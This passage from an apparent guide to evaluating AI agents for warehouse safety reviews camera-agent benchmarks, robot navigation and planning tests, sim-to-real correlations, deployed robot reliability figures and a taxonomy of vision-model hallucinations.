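FieldWorkArena gave models each video as still images, one per second up to a maximum of 30. For longer videos, the software spread the 30 images over the whole length, so in a ten-minute video they would be 20 seconds apart. If a forklift stays too close to a worker for two seconds in such a video, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no image shows it, in which case a better model would not help.

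The developers also cut each video into pieces of up to 30 seconds, analysed every piece at one frame a second and combined the results. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.18 to 0.50 for timing events, from 0.30 to 0.37 for recognition in videos, and from 0.43 to 0.48 for distances over time. They then tried passing the video analysis to Qwen3-VL, a smaller model that they ran locally with up to 768 frames. The timing score improved to 0.31 but the score for distances over time fell to 0.40, so more frames do not help with every task.

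Cutting up the video takes more computing time as the video gets longer, and warehouse cameras record continuously. Twelve cameras at one frame a second produce just over a million frames a day. This is why the mine agent discarded empty frames first. A benchmark score therefore measures both the model and the way frames are selected. If a vendor quotes a score obtained at one frame a second but installs the agent at one frame every ten seconds, the score no longer applies.

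### LogiScope-VQA and a year of surveillance footage

Zhou and colleagues started from 3.5 million clips that Cainiao's warehouses recorded between April 2025 and April 2026, none of them in the United States. They turned these into questions in five steps:

1. Software cut the footage into clips or single frames, either at fixed intervals or where an alarm had signalled a risk. It then discarded irrelevant background frames and duplicates, which left more than 7,000 samples.
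2. Annotators drew boxes around 18 kinds of object, such as people and electric forklifts, and recorded details such as whether a person wore a helmet. In each video they labelled only the frame that showed the risk most clearly.
3. Software inserted those details into 15 question templates. Twelve produce multiple-choice questions, and three produce open-ended ones about matters such as the risk in a scene, its likely consequences and the remedy.
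4. Two specialists each answered half of the questions and threw out the badly formed ones. A senior expert then answered them all again and settled any disagreements, and a third review concentrated on the disputed cases.
5. The team removed questions from over-represented categories.

The resulting dataset has 2,476 images, 2,918 videos and 10,274 questions. At least two people answered each question, which is careful by the standards of the field. The answering took 40 person-days, so annotators averaged at least 500 answers per person per day, or roughly one a minute. That is plenty of time to name the colour of a vest, but little time to judge from a wide-angle camera whether someone stood 1.9 or 2.1 metres from a forklift.

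Because of how the team chose the clips, LogiScope-VQA may also contain too few of the hazards that a site would most want a new agent to detect. Clips that an alarm picked out contain hazards that an existing system can already detect. Hazards that nobody noticed could enter only through the fixed-interval samples, where they are rare.

To add rare hazards, the team edited about 900 samples with Nano Banana 2, Google's image generator, placing people in situations such as standing on a forklift's forks or walking behind a reversing truck. Zhou and colleagues report that about 20.5 per cent of the dataset is synthetic. But 900 of the 5,394 pictures and videos would be at most 17 per cent, so the reported figure may be a share of the questions instead.

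Generated images are a sensible way to test hazards that would be unsafe to stage, such as a worker standing behind a reversing truck. But a model may react to traces of the editing, like an oddly sharp figure in a blurred scene, and then miss the same hazard in real footage. The main results do not separate real images from edited ones, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

IndustryEQA, an earlier benchmark for warehouse safety, relies more heavily on simulation. According to Zhou and colleagues, all of its roughly 1,300 samples come from virtual warehouses with simulated physics. The simulator records the exact position of every object, so annotators don't have to guess distances, but the scenes lack the dirty lenses and poor resolution of real cameras. iSafetyBench, the source of the earlier clip in which a model added a person on a conveyor belt, has the narrower task of testing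 whether a model recognises hazardous actions, and it uses a single question format.

### Where the models beat people and where they do not

LogiScope-VQA sorts its questions into ten tasks. The table compares GPT-5.5, the best model overall, with a baseline that always gives the commonest answer, and with people:

| Task | Commonest answer | GPT-5.5 | Students | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of one object | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
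| Details across several objects | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| The scene as a whole | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| General warehouse knowledge | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Spatial relations | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Role of an operator | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Access to restricted areas | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Fire | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Duties of staff | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
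| Correct operation of equipment | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The students scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5.5, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that the leading models have edged past the students. The models lead on warehouse knowledge and several of the risk tasks, but the students are far better at seeing detail. The paper's comparison with a "well-read scholar with poor eyesight" is fair. Poor eyesight is a serious weakness for this job, because an agent that knows the 2-metre rule still has to see where the person is standing.

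The students are a weak stand-in for the people who watch cameras now. Ten of them each answered about 1,000 questions over two weeks for 15 dollars, and they might have tried harder for better pay. The expert result comes from one logistics specialist, so it doesn't show how much experts differ.

The scores on the risk tasks are even harder to trust. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small model from 2024, got the highest scores for access to restricted areas (0.85) and correct operation of equipment (0.82). But it scored 0.34 and 0.30 on the two tasks about fine detail, barely above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. A model that can hardly make out details in a picture is unlikely to be the best of 20 at detecting forklift violations. Its habitual answers probably happen to match the most common answers on the risk tasks.

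Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the share of hazardous scenes and the share of harmless scenes that the model classifies correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, however lopsided the test set is. Buyers can ask for this figure or, better still, for the two shares separately.

A language model also grades the answers to LogiScope-VQA's open-ended questions, under stricter rules than FieldWorkArena's. An answer scores 0 if it omits any key point or contains a factual error, and additional correct details do not affect the score. Zhou and colleagues checked the grading model on 100 questions and found that it repeated its own decisions more than 93 per cent of the time and agreed with human experts more than 87 per cent of the time. The four best models scored 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 overall. Because these scores are so close and the grading model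 sometimes disagrees with experts about individual answers, the order of the four should carry little weight in a purchase.

Letting the models reason at length before answering had mixed effects. On a subset of the questions, Qwen3.5-Plus improved from 0.72 to 0.80 on the risk tasks, but Kimi-K2.6 fell from 0.71 to 0.57 on warehouse knowledge. Perception scores hardly changed among the stronger models. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule to what it has seen, but does little to help it detect a worker who is small and blurred in the image.

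### Too many alarms or too few

Zhou and colleagues use a risk bias score to measure whether a model tends to miss hazards or to raise false alarms. If *M* is the miss rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the score is

tanh( ½ log( (*M* + ε) / (*F* + ε) ) ).

The ratio compares the two kinds of error. Its natural logarithm is zero when they are equal, negative when false alarms dominate and positive when misses dominate. The function tanh then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. The tiny constant ε, 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Leaving it out, the formula simplifies to

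(*M* − *F*) / (*M* + *F*).

With a miss rate of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the score is −0.3 / 0.5 = −0.6, which counts as conservative. The simpler form also makes the weakness plain: the score depends only on the ratio of the errors and ignores how many there are. Here is what different pairs of rates would mean for the earlier warehouse, with 20 hazards among 10,000 clips a day:

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Risk bias score | Hazards missed per day | False alarms per day |
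|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.6 | 2 | 3,992 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 399 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 8 | 3,992 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.6 | 8 | 998 |

The useless agent in the third row gets the same "neutral" score as the excellent agent in the fourth. Stranger still, a model that misses none of 100 hazards and raises one false alarm in 100 harmless scenes scores almost exactly −1, the most extreme conservative bias possible.

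Most of the 20 models had negative scores, meaning they over-report, and only a quarter passed what Zhou and colleagues call a fairness audit. Their paper is inconsistent about which models over-report. The introduction describes the proprietary models as conservative and the open-source ones as more permissive, but in the later analysis the top proprietary models are near neutral and the open-source ones are spread across the whole range. A buyer therefore cannot infer a model's bias from whether it is proprietary or open-source.

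Over-reporting is not always a fault, since a missed hazard may be far worse for a site than a false alarm. Calling equal rates of the two errors "neutral" overlooks this difference.

The paired-image test in the same paper is more useful. The team matched 100 surveillance samples that showed real hazards with harmless samples from the same cameras at other times. It then measured recall on the hazardous samples and the false-alarm rate on the harmless ones. Most models had a recall above 0.6, but their false-alarm rates varied widely. Some raised alarms on too many harmless scenes, and others missed real threats.

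The pairing helps detect a model that may have learned to report a hazard whenever it sees a loading dock. If most of the hazards in a set of unrelated pictures happened at docks, such a model could score well without recognizing the hazards themselves. When the test shows the same dock with and without a hazard, the model raises an alarm both times, which increases its false-alarm rate.

The pictures in each pair could be matched even more closely. If the harmless picture shows an empty aisle, a model can pass by detecting that there is no forklift. A harder pair would show the same forklift and worker 1.5 metres apart in one picture and 3 metres apart in the other, so that the correct answer depends only on the distance.

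### What a site manager can learn from a score

Fujitsu presents FieldWorkArena both as a way to choose the best AI technology from a leaderboard and as evidence for using AI in the field. The first claim is partly right, because a manager can use benchmark results to drop weak candidates early. If a model does no better on spatial questions than always giving the most common answer, testing it on a 2-metre rule would waste time. The manager can also use the results to identify likely weak points, such as distant figures or long videos.

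A score cannot support the second claim, because a model that scores 0.8 on somebody else's footage could have almost any miss rate on a particular warehouse's cameras. LogiScope-VQA deliberately balances the types of hazard, so its mix of scenes does not match an ordinary working day. Many of its questions also direct the model's attention, for example by mentioning a woman in a blue top in frame 3 or giving the distance to check. The camera agent would have to find the person without such hints, among thousands of clips where nothing is wrong.

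Published tests also lose value as developers get to know them. In one competition for AI agents, the entrants' scores on public execution tasks did not correlate with their scores on hidden ones (ρ = −0.13, with 13 pairs of scores). With so few pairs, a moderate positive correlation is still possible, but the result gives no reason to rely on public scores. Zhou and colleagues have released their dataset publicly and given part of Cainiao's surveillance data to the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models for use in future models. If a later Qwen model does better on LogiScope-VQA, the reason may be that it trained on footage from the same cameras.

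A manager can avoid much of this by building a small private test from the site's own recordings. For the forklift agent, the manager would collect clips in which a forklift came too close and pair each with a harmless clip from the same camera at a similar time of day. Where possible, someone should measure the distances against floor markings, since annotators may disagree about a gap of 2 metres. The agent should receive each clip at the frame rate it will have in use, with the site's actual rule as its instruction and no hint about where to look.

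The manager then counts four outcomes for each camera: hazards reported, hazards missed, false alarms and clips handed to a person. Someone should also read the reports for invented details, because a report can flag the right clip for the wrong reason. The vendor should not see the clips before the test, because it may train the agent's next version on them, and the site would then need new ones.

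## Testing robots that move and handle goods

A tester can score a camera agent on recordings because its answers do not change the footage, but a robot truck's choices affect what its cameras see next. If it takes aisle B instead of aisle C, it meets different people and pallets, and a forklift driver may brake for it. A recording of one journey cannot show how another would have gone, so the tester has to let the robot act in a simulator, a laboratory or on a working site.

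### Where to let the robot act

A simulator calculates how the robot moves and draws what its cameras would see. Engineers can run thousands of journeys overnight, replay the same near miss with two versions of the robot's software, and have a simulated worker step in front of the robot without endangering anyone. But the simulated worker follows a path that somebody drew or programmed, while a real one may jump back, freeze, or assume the robot will give way.

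Laboratory trials use the robot's actual wheels, grippers and cameras, with a dummy in place of the person. They are slow and expensive. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that tests of real robots require resets, unlike tests of language models, and that this adds to the expense of the hardware. If a run takes one minute and the reset takes two, one person can get through 160 trials in an eight-hour shift. Resets also make the robot's job easier, because each trial starts with everything in its place, while on a working site a dropped box stays in the aisle until someone moves it.

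Accident counts from a live site reflect real working conditions, including dirt, odd loads and staff habits. But serious accidents are usually too rare for their rate to be measured, and a manager can't responsibly stage one by putting a person in the truck's path. Staff can also hide a fault by adapting to it. If drivers learn to avoid an aisle where the truck brakes badly, the accident count stays low even though the fault remains.

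An operator can use the simulator to search for failures and the laboratory to check them on the real machine, but can learn how often the situations that cause them occur only by observing the robot on site.

### What to count

Suppose a robot arm attempts 1,000 picks, each of which means lifting an item and putting it in the right container (the figures are illustrative):

| Outcome | Picks |
|---|---|
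| Correct at the first attempt | 985 |
| The robot drops or misses the item, then corrects itself | 10 |
| A person steps in and finishes the pick | 4 |
| The item ends up broken or in the wrong place, and nobody notices at the time | 1 |

Task success is the share of attempts that end in the required state. The maker of this arm could quote 98.5, 99.5 or 99.9 per cent, depending on whether it counts picks that the robot corrected itself and picks that a person rescued. The 99.5 per cent figure applies to unsupervised operation, because the four picks that a person rescued would have failed without help.

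Recovery from error is the share of errors that the robot corrects without help, which here is 10 out of 15, or 67 per cent. The tester should also record how long each recovery took and whether the robot did anything dangerous during it.

Human interventions per hour measure how much supervision a robot still needs. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour takes 100 minutes to make 1,000, so four interventions in that time amount to 2.4 an hour. A low figure can be misleading, because a robot that nobody watches gets no interventions however badly it works. It helps to count the interventions that the robot requested separately from those that a person started unasked, because the second kind usually means that the robot failed to detect its own error.

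Collision rate is the number of contacts divided by a measure of exposure, such as journeys, kilometres or hours. If a truck touches something twice in 100 journeys of 50 metres each, its rate is 0.02 per journey or 0.4 per kilometre. A vendor can lower the rate per hour by counting time when the truck is standing still, such as when it is charging. The record should include what the truck hit and at what speed, because brushing a carton and hitting an ankle each count as one contact.

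### IndustryNav and its 12 warehouses

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IndustryNav*, tested whether general-purpose VLMs could steer a robot through a busy warehouse. Five experts built 12 warehouses in Unity, a video-game engine, and filled them with racks, containers, forklifts and workers, some of which move along set paths. For each warehouse, the group picked four pairs of start and target points at random. A run then goes like this:

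1. The model receives a picture from the robot's camera, the robot's position and heading, the position and distance of the target, and a record of the last ten steps.
2. It chooses to go forward, turn 90 degrees left, turn 90 degrees right, or stop, and gives its reasons.
3. The software carries out the move and returns a new picture. The run ends when the model stops or after 70 steps.

A run succeeds if the robot finishes within 20 pixels of the target on an overhead map. Each forward move covers 34 pixels, so the closest point the robot can reach may be as far as about 24 pixels from the target, and even a perfect agent might fail a few runs.

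The software records a collision when the robot's position does not change as expected after a forward move. The collision ratio is the number of collisions divided by the number of forward moves in each run, averaged over all runs. The warning ratio is the average share of steps at which something in the robot's path appears to be less than 1 metre away. A separate neural network estimates that distance from the camera picture, so its errors affect the warning ratio.

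| Model | Success (%) | Collision ratio (%) | Warning ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 32.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL | 55.6 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.2 | 16.9 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 6.3 | 19.0 | 26.3 |
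| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |

The best model reached the target in about two-thirds of its runs, and on average nearly a third of its forward moves hit something. GPT-4o had the fewest collisions but rarely reached the target. A robot could avoid all collisions by turning on the spot for all 70 steps, so the collision ratio means little without the success ratio.

Averaging the ratios from separate runs can also give a misleading collision rate. Suppose a robot makes two forward moves in one run and collides once, then makes 60 in the next and collides three times. The average of the two ratios is 27.5 per cent, although only 4 of the 62 moves (6.5 per cent) ended in a collision. A robot that keeps pushing against the same shelf adds a collision with every push, and hitting a shelf counts the same as hitting a person. Nobody can therefore convert 32 per cent into a number of injuries.

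The test is easier than real work in one respect, because the simulation pauses between steps and a forklift doesn't move while the model computes its next action. It is harder in others, since the models had no special training for the task and no laser scanner. The group also left out larger reasoning models because they would be too slow for a robot. Newer models may well score higher.

The individual runs are more informative than the averages. In one run, GPT-5-mini correctly turned away from a worker and a forklift blocking its path. In another, it kept turning left and right because it failed to detect a shelf between it and the target. In a third, it wrongly identified the path ahead as clear and drove into a shelf. Runs with moving people and vehicles had less success and more collisions than runs without them.

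### Changing a plan when the scene has changed

A truck sent to fetch a pallet may find the wrapping torn or another pallet in front of it. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, tests whether models revise a plan when they meet problems like these. It uses 108 simulated household tasks, mostly in kitchens. In one, the agent has to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. If the mug is dirty at the start, the agent must wash it before drinking, and if the sink is full, it must empty the sink before washing.

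The simulator handles the walking and grasping, so a failure reflects the model's planning. At each turn the model receives pictures from before and after its last action and a list of past actions marked "success" or "failure". It writes a plan for everything that remains, and the simulator carries out only the first step. A task is complete when every goal is met, which in kitchens includes turning off the tap and closing the fridge. The software ends a run after ten impossible actions in a row, too many repetitions, or more steps than the limit allows.

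| Model | Tasks completed with pictures (%) | Without pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (one run) | 71.3 | 25.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 4.2 |

Testers should also run a robot's planner without visual input, as in the right-hand column. The best model still completed over a third of the tasks, some of which it could pass by washing every plate, dirty or not. Only the difference between the columns is evidence that a model uses visual input.

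The group also varied the feedback. When the simulator no longer reported whether each action had worked, Kimi-K2.5 fell from 68.8 to 55.2 per cent, because it had to work out from the pictures alone when an action had failed. When the simulator explained each failure, GPT-4o rose from 23.4 to 41.2 per cent. Qwen3-VL did better with explanations but no pictures (38.3 per cent) than with pictures but no explanations (32.4 per cent). A sensor that reports "gripper empty" may therefore help some robots recover from errors more than a better camera would.

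Weaker models often repeated an action that had already failed until the software stopped the run. In a warehouse, a truck could keep nudging the same pallet. Tupini and colleagues also found that some bad plans came from perception errors, such as GPT-4o mistaking reflections in a pan for flames.

### Noticing a hazard before acting

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise a danger before a robot touches anything. They filmed 164 tasks at a laboratory's workbench, fume hood and sink, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The model should let the robot proceed with harmless tasks, check first on low-risk ones, stop and alert someone when the risk is moderate, and refuse when it is high. No robot carries out the models' plans, so the benchmark does not test movement.

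The models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote open answers that listed the unsafe factors, explained the danger and gave a plan. The safety score is the average of ten measures of the open answers.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions correct (%) | 92.0 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Safety score | 87.3 | 53.7 | 51.2 | 41.7 |
| Unsafe factors found (%) | 84.8 | 70.4 | 54.9 | 33.1 |
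| Moderate and high risks underestimated (%) | 5.5 | 32.9 | 26.5 | 28.6 |
| Plan quality according to a GPT-4o judge | 88.4 | 86.6 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Plans that match the experts' plans (%) | 85.4 | 50.0 | 41.5 | 32.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did equally well on the multiple-choice questions, but Claude found far more of the unsafe factors. Multiple-choice options list the possible dangers, much as the questions in LogiScope-VQA contain hints about where to look.

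GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of any model but underestimated almost a third of the moderate and high risks. The average score can hide this because accuracy on those tasks makes up only a tenth of it. A buyer should look at the underestimated risks separately.

The last two rows differ by 45 points for GPT-4o and by only 3 for people. Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's gap to a judge that scores plans too high. A plan can also be safe without matching the expert's, so they treat the match as a reference measure. Even so, a score of 78 from a judge that is itself GPT-4o is weak evidence that GPT-4o's plans are safe.

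The models also tended to overlook glassware and other transparent objects in favour of opaque ones. The nearest equivalents in a warehouse are glass partitions and stretch film. Close-up views from the wrist cameras helped more with fine detail than distant views did, so moving a camera could change a robot's ability to detect hazards even with the same software.

### Faults in the benchmarks themselves

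*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu et al., 2026) surveys how researchers build tests for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces. It recommends checking every benchmark for coverage, ambiguity and leakage. All three benchmarks above illustrate the need for these checks.

A coverage check tests whether the tasks span the whole job or only the cases that were easy to produce. IndustryNav has no injured people on the floor and no workers climbing down from vehicles, because such animations were too expensive to make. AsgardBench removed the pepper shaker because it looks almost the same as the salt shaker. Removing it makes the results easier to interpret, but a warehouse may stock two nearly identical cartons side by side.

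A task or score is ambiguous when users can read it in more than one way. The introduction to *IndustryNav* describes the collision rate as the share of runs with a collision, but the formula counts collisions per forward move. Similarly, the published prompt lists left and right turns among the allowed actions, but its answer format offers sideways steps instead. This mismatch may have confused some models and lowered their scores.

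Leakage means that a model is unfairly familiar with the test. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new tasks based on examples by human experts, and GPT-5.2 then got the highest safety score. Human annotators wrote the reference answers to the open questions, so the advantage may be small. But the two next-best models were only about one point behind, so even a small advantage could affect the ranking.

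A simulator update may change the lighting or the way objects slide, so that the same robot gets a different score. Lai and colleagues call this drift. Testers should therefore record the simulator's version along with the robot's. Scores can also vary by chance between runs. Tupini and colleagues found this even with the models' randomness set to zero, so they reported the median of several runs for most models.

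Builders increasingly use AI models to generate scenes, tasks and labels. Lai and colleagues conclude that this often replaces the work of making them with the work of checking them. If a site generates 10,000 warehouse scenes overnight, someone still has to find out how many contain an impossible task or a wrong label.

### How far simulated scores predict real ones

Several groups have run the same robot programs in simulation and in reality. Robotics researchers call such a program, which turns camera images into movements, a policy. They usually report Pearson's correlation between the two sets of scores. If *x* is a policy's real score, *y* its simulated score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* the averages over all policies, then

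*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √( Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)² ).

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a simulator from a two- to five-minute video of a real scene. Software turns the video into a three-dimensional copy made of small coloured discs, and a physics engine calculates how objects move when the robot touches them. The process usually takes under an hour, so an operator could plausibly copy its own packing bench. *DREAM* (2026) also reconstructs real scenes, while *WorldComposer* (2026) creates similar scenes, called digital cousins. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network to generate the video the robot's cameras would record.

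| Study | Comparison | Pearson *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies, three tasks | 0.91 |
| *DREAM* | Three policies, two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies, against the RoboArena leaderboard | 0.989 |

These are strong results, but they come from small numbers of policies. With only three, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. RoboArena is also an imperfect standard for comparison. Volunteers compare pairs of policies on real robots, and the leaderboard blog post reports that some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which it describes as benchmark hacking.

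Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the simulator. Jain and colleagues tested their policies on LIBERO, a popular older benchmark with hand-built scenes, and nearly all scored between 90 and 95 per cent. On real robots, the same policies ranged from poor to good. So a vendor's score of 95 per cent on LIBERO would be almost no evidence of how well its robot performs.

Their own simulator is also limited, because it could rank the policies only after they had extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations. Without that training, the correlation was too low. The tested policy therefore differs slightly from the one the operator would install, which matters for a certificate that applies only to an exact version.

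A high correlation also doesn't show that simulated success rates are close to real ones. If four policies succeed 95, 90, 85 and 80 per cent of the time in reality and 55, 50, 45 and 40 per cent in simulation, *r* is exactly 1, though every simulated score is 40 points too low. In *DREAM*, simulated success was at or below the real rate in every case, so any error was on the cautious side. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four policies on four tasks from 20 matched starting positions each. It reports strong correlations but biased simulated scores, and argues that the simulator is still useful because a policy that does much better in simulation will probably do better in reality. That is enough for a developer choosing between two versions, but not for an operator who has to know whether a robot fails once in 100 attempts or once in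 1,000.

More simulated runs do not remove the bias. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), increasing the number of simulated starting positions to 200 considerably narrowed the wide margins of error. But the extra runs make only the simulated rate more precise, and the estimate of the real rate still depends on the real trials.

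Operators can use real trials to correct the simulator. They run some trials in both settings from the same starting positions, then add the average difference to the average of a much larger set of simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives figures for three such experiments, each with 60 paired trials:

| | Diffusion Policy | π0, first case | π0, second case |
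|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score in the same trials | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Correlation from trial to trial | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of the real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |

Diffusion Policy averaged 0.174 over 700 further simulated runs. Adding the difference of 0.058 gives a corrected estimate of 0.232. The differences vary about half as much as the real scores, so the operator would need about half as many real trials for the same precision.

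In the second π0 case, the method gives a worse estimate than the 60 real trials alone, because the differences between real and simulated scores vary twice as much as the real scores. Very few of those trials failed, and the simulator did not predict which ones would. The simulator helped least in this case, but a robot ready for unsupervised work should also fail so rarely that the question is when failures happen.

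All these comparisons involve robots that handle objects. None tests whether simulated people react to a truck as real people do, so an operator should not assume that a correlation of 0.9 also holds for collision rates in a shared aisle.

### What robots already do on working sites

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed 14 robot tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a robot can cope with new objects and places, and assigned each task to one of five stages as of February 2026:

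| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Robots have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting parcels, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
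| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots work commercially, with proven economic value, and meet safety and quality thresholds | Picking items of varying weight and fragility, underwater inspection |

Warehouse picking is the most advanced of the handling tasks. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person in the rare cases it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Rivière and Denain estimate that such deployments are over 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9 per cent, based on interviews with roboticists and not on published counts. A robot that is 99 per cent reliable fails ten times as often as one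 that is 99.9 per cent reliable.

Parcel sorting is less mature. The robot maker Figure released an unedited one-hour video of a humanoid turning parcels so that a scanner could read their barcodes. The company claimed 95 per cent accuracy, and the robot worked at about a quarter of a typical worker's speed. The video is better evidence than the usual short clips, but the company chose the hour and the parcels, and did not show the robot handling other types or sizes.

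DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no human interventions. About five napkins were still folded badly, which shows that a robot can fail without anyone intervening. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but many unusual situations required a person to take over by remote control. The claim would be much easier to assess with a count of takeovers per hour.

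Developers are also trying to replace some of those interventions with a second model that watches the first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested general-purpose models as supervisors of a VLA that controlled a robot arm. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail, but overall the supervised VLA still did worse than the VLA alone. The best supervisors closed most of the gap, and the strongest helped with tasks the VLA could not do by itself. These results, which are the developer's own, suggest that an operator should test the pair together before assuming a second model adds safety.

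The assessment is more encouraging for the robot truck, since navigation is the most mature of the abilities assessed. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass, and that simulation transfers to reality more reliably for navigation. Amazon's Proteus already moves loads of up to 400 kilograms at about 4 kilometres an hour.

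Where nobody has published a failure rate, people sometimes infer high reliability from companies' continued use of a robot. Continued use is reasonable evidence that the robot can do the work, but weaker evidence that it is safe, because its good record may be due to barriers, slow speeds or alert staff. Vulcan, for example, works in a zone without people.

Rivière and Denain warn most firmly against assuming that a robot can cope with a new setting unless its makers have shown it doing so. Most demonstrations show a robot that its makers trained for one task in one setting. This limitation is acceptable in a warehouse that keeps its layout, stock and packaging stable. When any of these change, the earlier success rate is only a guess at how the robot will perform.

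### Fourteen failures a day

A robot that makes 600 picks an hour for 24 hours makes 14,400 picks a day. The number of failures depends heavily on the last decimal place:

| Success rate | Failures per day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 720 | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 144 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 14.4 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.99% | 1.4 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

At a 99.9 per cent success rate, the robot drops or misplaces about 14 items a day. If each takes a person two minutes to deal with, that is about 29 minutes of work, and one employee could look after a dozen such robots in an ordinary shift. At 95 per cent, a single robot would need 24 hours of help a day. The warehouse can also put right most of the damage by repacking a crushed carton or refunding a customer, and a scanner or scale further down the line can catch many of the misplaced items.

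The same percentage has very different consequences when a failure means contact with a person. Suppose the robot truck runs for 16 hours a day, passes close to someone 20 times an hour, and avoids contact 99.9 per cent of the time. That makes 320 encounters a day and one contact about every three days, or more than 100 a year. To reduce this to one a year, the truck would have to avoid contact in about 99.9991 per cent of encounters.

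A crushed foot cannot be undone, and thousands of successful deliveries do not offset it. If the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model makes such an error, no later station can catch it, and the only safeguard is the protective stop that operates beneath the model. Testers should therefore never combine dropped loads and contacts with people in one success rate.

Fourteen dropped items a day are tolerable only if nobody is underneath. In Vulcan's zone, a falling box damages only itself. If an operator moved the same arm to a bench where people pack orders, some drops could injure someone, so the target for drops would have to be far stricter.

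## Measuring hallucination in vision-language models

A camera agent can correctly flag a near miss but write that three people were in danger when there was only one. This kind of error is called a hallucination. Researchers began counting hallucinations in 2018, in models that wrote one-line captions for photographs. Current work still uses their formulas and often draws photographs from the same collection.

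### Kinds of hallucination at a work site

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, sort errors in answers about images into inventions, mischaracterisations, misread text and miscounts. For the warehouse it helps to divide some of these further and to add invented rules:

| Kind | What the camera or manual shows | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | A forklift alone in an aisle | A worker is standing behind the forklift |
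| Wrong attribute | A worker in an orange vest | The worker has no safety vest |
| Wrong count | Two people at the loading dock | Three people are at the loading dock |
| Wrong relation | A worker next to a parked forklift | The worker is under the raised forks |
| Misread text | A bay marked 18 | The near miss was in bay 13 |
| Invented event | A forklift passing a stack of boxes | The forklift knocked a box over |
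| Invented rule | A manual that requires 2 metres of clearance | The manual requires 3 metres |

Someone has to check the report against the manual to catch an invented rule, because the picture doesn't show which rules exist. The mine agent cannot invent a rule because its software restricts it to rule numbers from a fixed list, but it can still choose the wrong number.

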